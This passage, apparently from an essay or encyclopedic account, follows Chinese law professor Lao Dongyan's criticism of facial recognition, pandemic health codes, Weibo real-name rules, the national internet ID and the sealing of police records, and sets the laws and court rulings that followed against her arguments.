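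### Efficiency and security

Defenders of facial recognition usually say that it saves time and keeps people safe. Lao answered the first point by arguing that a slightly quicker entrance is not worth the risk of leaks and misuse. She measured neither the time saved nor the risk, and her argument is easier to make about a safari park than about a subway, where a few seconds per passenger add up over millions of journeys. Yet under the Beijing plan, some of the time saved would have come from giving people on the white list a faster check. A card could also have admitted them to the faster channel, so the plan would still have had trouble meeting the necessity principle.

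The security argument for facial recognition is harder for Lao to answer. A hotel guest can show an identity card instead of a face, but a fugitive will avoid both, and a search for fugitives would not work if people could opt out. A narrow search for named suspects might therefore pass even a strict test of necessity, and the exceptions in Lao's scheme could allow it. The subway plan was much broader because it would have graded every passenger.

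The security justification can also expand without limit, as Lao argued when discussing checks on bags, bodies and faces. Lee and Zhou find the same weakness in Chinese law, where "public security" has no clear boundary and overrides most of the protections. They cite the use of facial recognition against jaywalkers and people who wore pyjamas in public.

In a 2019 survey of more than 6,000 people, reported by Asia Times, 74 per cent wanted to be able to prove their identity with traditional documents, and 79 per cent feared that their facial data would leak. The survey shows public support for a choice of identification methods, but Lao was asking for more than that.

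### After the ruling

Lao also judged the Guo Bing rulings by their likely consequences. She predicted that customers would conclude that suing was not worth it, since Guo had spent a year and a half in court for 1,038 yuan. She expected companies to carry on as before, knowing that few customers sue and that the worst outcome was deleting some data and paying a small sum.

The law had already begun to change when her article appeared. The Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretation on facial recognition took effect in August 2021. If a property manager makes face scans the only way into a compound, Article 10 requires courts to support residents who object and ask for a reasonable alternative. Article 8 lets courts order the losing company to pay reasonable legal fees, which reduces the cost that Lao expected would deter claimants.

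A young man named Gu Cheng benefited from both articles. The manager of his apartment complex in Tianjin had made facial recognition the only way in. Gu had agreed to it when he moved in, but later objected several times, and in 2021 he sued. The district court rejected his claim because he could not show that his data had leaked and because it accepted that the scans helped control the pandemic. On 18 May 2022 the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court reversed the decision. It gave the manager five days to delete Gu's data and provide another way in. It also awarded Gu 6,200 yuan for legal fees.

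The appeal court found no evidence that pandemic rules had required face scans. But it considered the system lawful for residents who agreed to it, and it did not order the written proof of deletion that Gu had requested, so Lao's objection about verification applies here too. Gu's success does not refute Lao's prediction, since one case is little evidence of how many people sue and the court relied on the new rules. It does show that better rules can make it worthwhile to sue.

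Her prediction about companies has more support. In February 2023, eighteen months after the new rules took effect, a Shanghai compound of 2,882 households made face scans the only way to use its lifts. Xinmin Evening News (2023) reported that a resident who lived above the tenth floor came home from work and could not get the lift to move. He called the police, who fetched a security guard to start it by scanning his own face.

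National regulation followed in 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, dated 13 March and effective from 1 June. The measures require a specific purpose, "sufficient necessity" and the method that least affects people's rights. Where a business relies on consent, people must give it separately and voluntarily after full notice, and can withdraw it. If another method would do the same job, facial recognition must not be the only option. Businesses must assess the risks in advance and keep the assessment for at least three years, and those that store 100,000 faces must register with the authorities.

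These provisions address much of Lao's criticism about consent, necessity and the lack of special protection. They also require companies to document their precautions, but do not specify who bears the burden of proof in court or provide an independent check on deletion. They regulate facial recognition without prohibiting it in principle, and they exempt research and algorithm training. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) explains that regulators changed the 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much.

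There is no evidence that Lao caused any of these changes. The court rules came before her article, and she was one of many critics. In late 2020, Nanjing had ordered property sales centres to remove their facial recognition systems, and Hangzhou had drafted a rule against compulsory scans in housing compounds.

It is also unclear how much the 2025 measures have changed practice. Shortly before they took effect, People's Daily reported that some compounds still admitted residents only by facial recognition and that illegal platforms sold facial data for half a yuan per person. The measures were still on the government's website in June 2026, but no published record of penalties shows how strictly the authorities enforce them.

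The rules are weakest against the state, where Lao's criticism began. The measures allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, which is the justification a subway would give. Lee and Zhou explain that under the Personal Information Protection Law, a state agency that misuses personal data is answerable only through administrative channels, which rely on agencies to correct themselves, while a company can also face civil liability. The measures encourage businesses to verify identities through national databases so that they store less facial data. That should reduce leaks from badly run companies, but it makes people more dependent on the officials, whom Lao had said she feared more.

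## Public comment on pandemic tracking, online identity and police records

In 2019 Tsinghua suspended Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had criticised the Communist Party. Lao was one of nearly 300 staff and students who signed a letter supporting him, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy. She published most of her later comments under her name alone on Weibo and WeChat, where she reached far more people than a university letter could, but censors could delete her posts.

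China Digital Times reports that in 2020 she criticised the government's first response to Covid-19 and called for respect for freedom of speech. She also warned against letting facial recognition and health codes become normal after the pandemic. Health codes were phone passes that used traffic-light colours to show whether the holder could move about freely.

### Pandemic controls and the health code

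On 29 January 2022 Lao published a long text called "Facing the Real World", which Taiwan News describes as the transcript of a speech. In it she collected cases of people harmed by the enforcement of Covid-19 rules. A hospital turned away a woman eight months pregnant because she came from a high-risk area, although she had tested negative, and she miscarried outside. An old man with a heart attack missed his chance of treatment because he had to wait for a test. A mother who had collected her daughter from school walked the streets with her until dawn because officials at a checkpoint would not let them go home, even after eighteen rounds of testing. Lao wrote that everything was done "in the name of security or social stability".

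The authorities said such rules were necessary to stop infections. Lao's cases show officials applying the rules where they protected nobody, but they cannot show whether the rules prevented more deaths than they caused.

Two of her other examples directly concern criminal law. A township party secretary in Shandong had warned petitioners that there were a hundred ways to "criminalize" them, and a county head in Henan had threatened to isolate and detain people who "maliciously" came home for the Spring Festival. The legality principle is meant to prevent officials like these from choosing whom to punish and then looking for an offence.

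Lao also told a story about a king in medieval Central Asia who promoted messengers with good news and fed those with bad news to tigers. The story supports her earlier plea for free speech, because a government that punishes bad news will not hear about its own mistakes. She also blamed people who kept quiet, including herself, and wrote that it was time to consider "a firm counterattack". Censors deleted the text from Weibo within 20 minutes, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, and from WeChat after two hours, according to Taiwan News.

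In May 2022 she objected to Beijing's transport authority linking passengers' payment data to their identities and health codes. The government promised to use the data only for disease control. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports her reply that a promise was not enough, because without legislation the victims of a leak or theft would have no means of redress. She added that the link would show the authorities at once who people were, where they went and whom they knew, and that officials could keep using the health code to restrict movement indefinitely.

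This argument is more careful than the one in her subway essay because it does not assume that officials have bad motives. An official who means to keep the promise may later receive different orders, and passengers cannot easily enforce it in court.

Lao also made the point more personally, writing, "I'm human, not a zoo animal." Censors deleted the post on a Monday, and that Wednesday she published two more calling for laws to limit facial, voice and emotion recognition. She tagged the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, where she had worked until the previous June. There is no sign that either acted on her request, and the government kept using health codes to control movement until it abandoned its zero-Covid policy at the end of the year.

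By September 2022 Lao had more than 400,000 followers on Weibo. That month, shortly before the Communist Party's national congress, her followers found that all her posts were gone. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, could not establish who had removed them or why, and Lao declined to comment. The timing suggests censorship, but some other critics had voluntarily toned down their comments before the congress, so Lao may have removed the posts herself.

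### Hurt feelings and real names

Lao was commenting on Weibo again by September 2023, when the national legislature asked for opinions on a revision of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. This law lets police impose fines and up to 15 days' detention for offences too minor to count as crimes, such as street brawls and petty theft. The draft would have extended these penalties to speech or clothing "detrimental to the spirit of the Chinese nation" or hurtful to its feelings, according to the China Media Project, a research group.

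Hong Kong Free Press' *Clothing that hurts the feelings of the nation may soon be outlawed* (2023) reported that Lao wrote that such a vague standard would lead to arbitrary punishment. Judges usually have a judicial interpretation to guide them when words in the criminal code are vague, but under the draft a police officer would have decided what hurt the nation's feelings. Lao also expected the clause to encourage extreme nationalism, isolate China further and damage relations between the police and the public.

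The draft did not specify which clothes it meant. People interviewed in Beijing mostly thought it was a response to people wearing Japanese dress at places or on dates connected with the war, and several wanted the law to punish that. One said that wearing a kimono at the memorial to the Nanjing massacre would cause real psychological harm. A clause limited to such places would have met this concern, but the police had already gone further without one when they detained a woman who was wearing a kimono in the street in Suzhou in August 2022. Fortune (2024) reported that the legislature dropped the "hurt feelings" wording in June 2024 after the public outcry. Lao was one of many objectors, including law professors in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

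In October 2023 Weibo began telling its most popular users that their pages would have to show their real names. Users with more than a million followers had until the end of the month, and those with more than 500,000 had until the end of the year. The policy mainly targeted people who wrote about politics, finance and entertainment, according to the South China Morning Post's *Crackdown on anonymous Chinese social media accounts heightens concerns over privacy*. It followed new rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, on accounts that publish news and opinion independently of official media.

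Lao asked whether the policy would work and whether the authorities should respect people's right to speak anonymously. She also warned that online abuse could extend into real life, especially for users with distinctive names, and that swindlers could use the information to choose targets.

Hu Xijin, a commentator at the state-owned newspaper Global Times, gave the best-known defence of displaying users' real names. Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) reports his argument that the public should know who is addressing it. Platforms had registered users' real names since 2012, so the government could already find anyone, and in Hu's view freedom of speech protects people from public power, not from their readers. But if the government already has the names, displaying them mainly helps strangers, including the abusers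 and swindlers Lao was worried about. Some patriotic bloggers who usually agreed with Hu also opposed him on this. One with more than two million followers feared that angry readers would complain to his employer and get him fired.

Weibo went ahead. Some popular users closed their accounts, and others deleted large numbers of followers, presumably to get below the threshold.

### The internet ID

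Under real-name registration, each company collects its own data. Some sites require only a name and phone number, others require an identity card number, and Huawei's cloud software requires a face scan as well. On 26 July 2024, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration proposed a central alternative called the internet ID.

Users enter their identity card details in an app run by the ministry and scan their faces. They receive a "web number", a string of letters and digits that does not show who they are, and a "web certificate", a digital credential containing that number. When they register with a shopping site, for example, they present the credential instead of their name or card number. The ministry's system confirms that it belongs to a real person without giving the site their details. Platforms should not then ask for more personal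 information in plain text, according to Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*.

The government mainly argued that companies would hold less personal data and so could leak less. The danger was real, since in 2020 hackers had obtained the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo. The ministry also stressed that the system was voluntary.

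Lao replied on Weibo on 30 July that "the real intention is to step up the control of individual expressions online," as translated in Bloomberg's *China's Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024). She called the protection of personal information a facade. She pointed out that people had already given their data to hundreds of sites and apps, so a new number could do little to protect it.

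That weakens the government's case but does not defeat it, because past leaks are no reason to keep giving companies new data. The ministry's own record is a better objection. In 2022 someone leaked a police database with the details of a billion citizens, about twice as many as in the Weibo breach. A single national store of identity data would be an even more attractive target.

PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Lao also compared the internet ID to "installing a monitor for everyone's online behavior" and said it would make search histories easy to collect. The credential alone would not do this, because search engines keep those records themselves, but the ministry could record which services each person signs up to. Zheng Fang, a Tsinghua artificial intelligence professor, told Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, that each person's web number is unique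 and stays the same for life. Officials could use that number to match records from different platforms much more easily.

Her strongest argument compared the web number to the health code. She feared that going online would become "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy", as quoted in Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*. Just as officials could confine people by turning their health codes red, they could shut people out of every platform that relied on the web number by cancelling it. By contrast, a user banned from Weibo can still post elsewhere, as CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) points out. The danger depends on whether other ways of logging in disappear, which the draft did not require.

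Weibo users sympathetic to the government attacked Lao's post, and it soon disappeared. Weibo then barred her from posting for 90 days for "violating relevant rules". At the time, she was near the end of her visit to Toronto and had 800,000 followers, twice as many as when her account was emptied two years earlier. A philosophy professor permanently lost his Weibo account over a critical essay. Weibo also blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID".

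The government said it received more than 17,000 comments on the draft and that the media and internet users supported its aims. Much of the system already existed when the public was asked to comment. Liu (2025), in *China tightens internet controls with new centralised form of virtual ID*, traces the idea to a police official who proposed it at the legislature's annual meeting in March 2024. But according to the China Media Project, the ministry had filed patents for such a system in 2015 and 2016 and released a pilot app in June 2023. More than 80 apps began trials within days of the draft's publication.

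Six government departments issued the final rules in May 2025, and they took effect on 15 July. They differed little from the draft. Liu found almost no criticism online this time. Xiao Qiang, who studies internet freedom at Berkeley, thought the authorities had left a long gap after the proposal so that critics could "blow off steam".

The internet ID remained voluntary under the final rules. By May 2025 users had downloaded the app 16 million times and six million had registered, about one in 180 Chinese internet users. At that level of use, cancelling someone's web number would do little harm. No later figures are available to show how many people joined after the rules took effect. The pressure to join could still grow, because the rules make government departments responsible for promoting the system. Haochen Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, expected the government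 to offer conveniences until people found it hard to stay out.

A draft cybercrime law would bring about part of what Lao feared through different means. It would give the police and other authorities wider powers to suspend people's communication services and financial accounts in cybercrime cases, without meaningful oversight, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance* (2026). No public comments by Lao on the draft, or on any other subject in 2026, are available.

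### Sealing police records

The legislature adopted the revised public-order law in June 2025. Its new Article 136 requires the police to seal the records of all offences under the law, including drug use. The police may not publish the records and may share them only with state agencies handling cases or organisations that national regulations allow to request them.

Article 136 was meant to stop a small offence from ruining a person's prospects. Chinese police handle about eight million public-order cases a year. Employers had routinely demanded proof of a clean record, even for food delivery jobs, and local police stations had issued certificates that listed every minor infraction. The Ministry of Public Security began to restrict these certificates in 2016, so Article 136 largely put existing practice into law, according to China Policy, a newsletter on Chinese public policy.

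Hardly anyone objected until 27 November 2025, when a drug rehabilitation centre in Xinjiang posted a video about the article on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A commenter using a local tourism bureau's account asked which "young master" had been taking drugs, implying that the rule was meant to protect the children of the rich and powerful. The comment went viral, according to The Diplomat's *Understanding China’s Controversy Over Sealing Petty Offense Records* (2025). Users then turned on lawyers who had supported sealing, especially Lao and Zhao Hong, an administrative law professor at Peking University. Some accused the academics of manipulating the legislature.

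Lao defended Zhao on Weibo on 30 November. The most detailed account of her post comes from a hostile preprint, *Critiquing Tsinghua University Professor Lao Dongyan’s Support* (2025), which relies on a Chinese news site. By this account, she said it was a serious misreading to call the article a privilege made for one professor, and that people were conducting a witch-hunt instead of discussing how the rule worked. She added that experts routinely help to amend laws and that online abuse should not drive them out. She said she supported sealing because it prevented lasting discrimination, not because she condoned drug use. The post drew many hostile comments.

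The preprint grants that Lao was right to distinguish sealing a record from deleting it. It mainly objects that she considered the harm to people with records in detail but largely ignored the harm secrecy might do to everyone else, since employers and neighbours might lose information they needed to protect themselves. It also accuses Lao of dismissing reasonable worries along with personal abuse, and appeals to Xi Jinping's doctrine of national security, which makes the people's safety the purpose of security policy and political security its foundation.

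Many people worried that bus drivers and schoolteachers could hide a history of addiction, and the harm that drugs did to China in modern times made the subject more emotional. Yang (2025), in *Record-sealing rule concerns addressed*, reports that legal experts responded that ride-hailing drivers, teachers and security guards must still prove they have no record of drug use. The police also keep their own files and continue to follow up and test people after treatment.

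This answers the most alarming examples but not every case. For example, there may be no regulation that entitles a family to ask about the record of a carer they want to hire for an elderly parent. Whether such gaps matter depends on how often a record of drug use predicts harm at work. Neither the preprint nor Lao's post, as the preprint reports it, offers evidence on that. The preprint's point about reasonable critics is fair if its summary of her post is accurate. Its appeal to political security adds little, because the state can still see the records.

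Legislative officials responded to the charge of special privilege on 23 December. According to City News Service's *China Clarifies Sealing of Minor Offense Records Under Revised Law* (2025), they said that special interests had not influenced the law and that authorities had long kept information about drug treatment confidential. They added that nobody had objected to Article 136 between its publication and late November.

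That silence is weak evidence of public support. The June 2024 draft dealt with sealing minors' records. The version covering everyone appeared only in the final draft, which the legislature adopted without consulting the public on it. NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) concludes that the legislature followed its own rules and that the story of scheming professors "amounts to a conspiracy theory". But it also argues that the legislature's methods of informing and consulting the public may not be working.

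In this dispute Lao was, unusually, defending the work of the Ministry of Public Security against members of the public. The ministry was the law's principal drafter and also runs the internet ID. Article 136, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects people from employers and neighbours but leaves the police with all the data they had before, so it does not reduce the official access to personal information that she had criticised since 2019.
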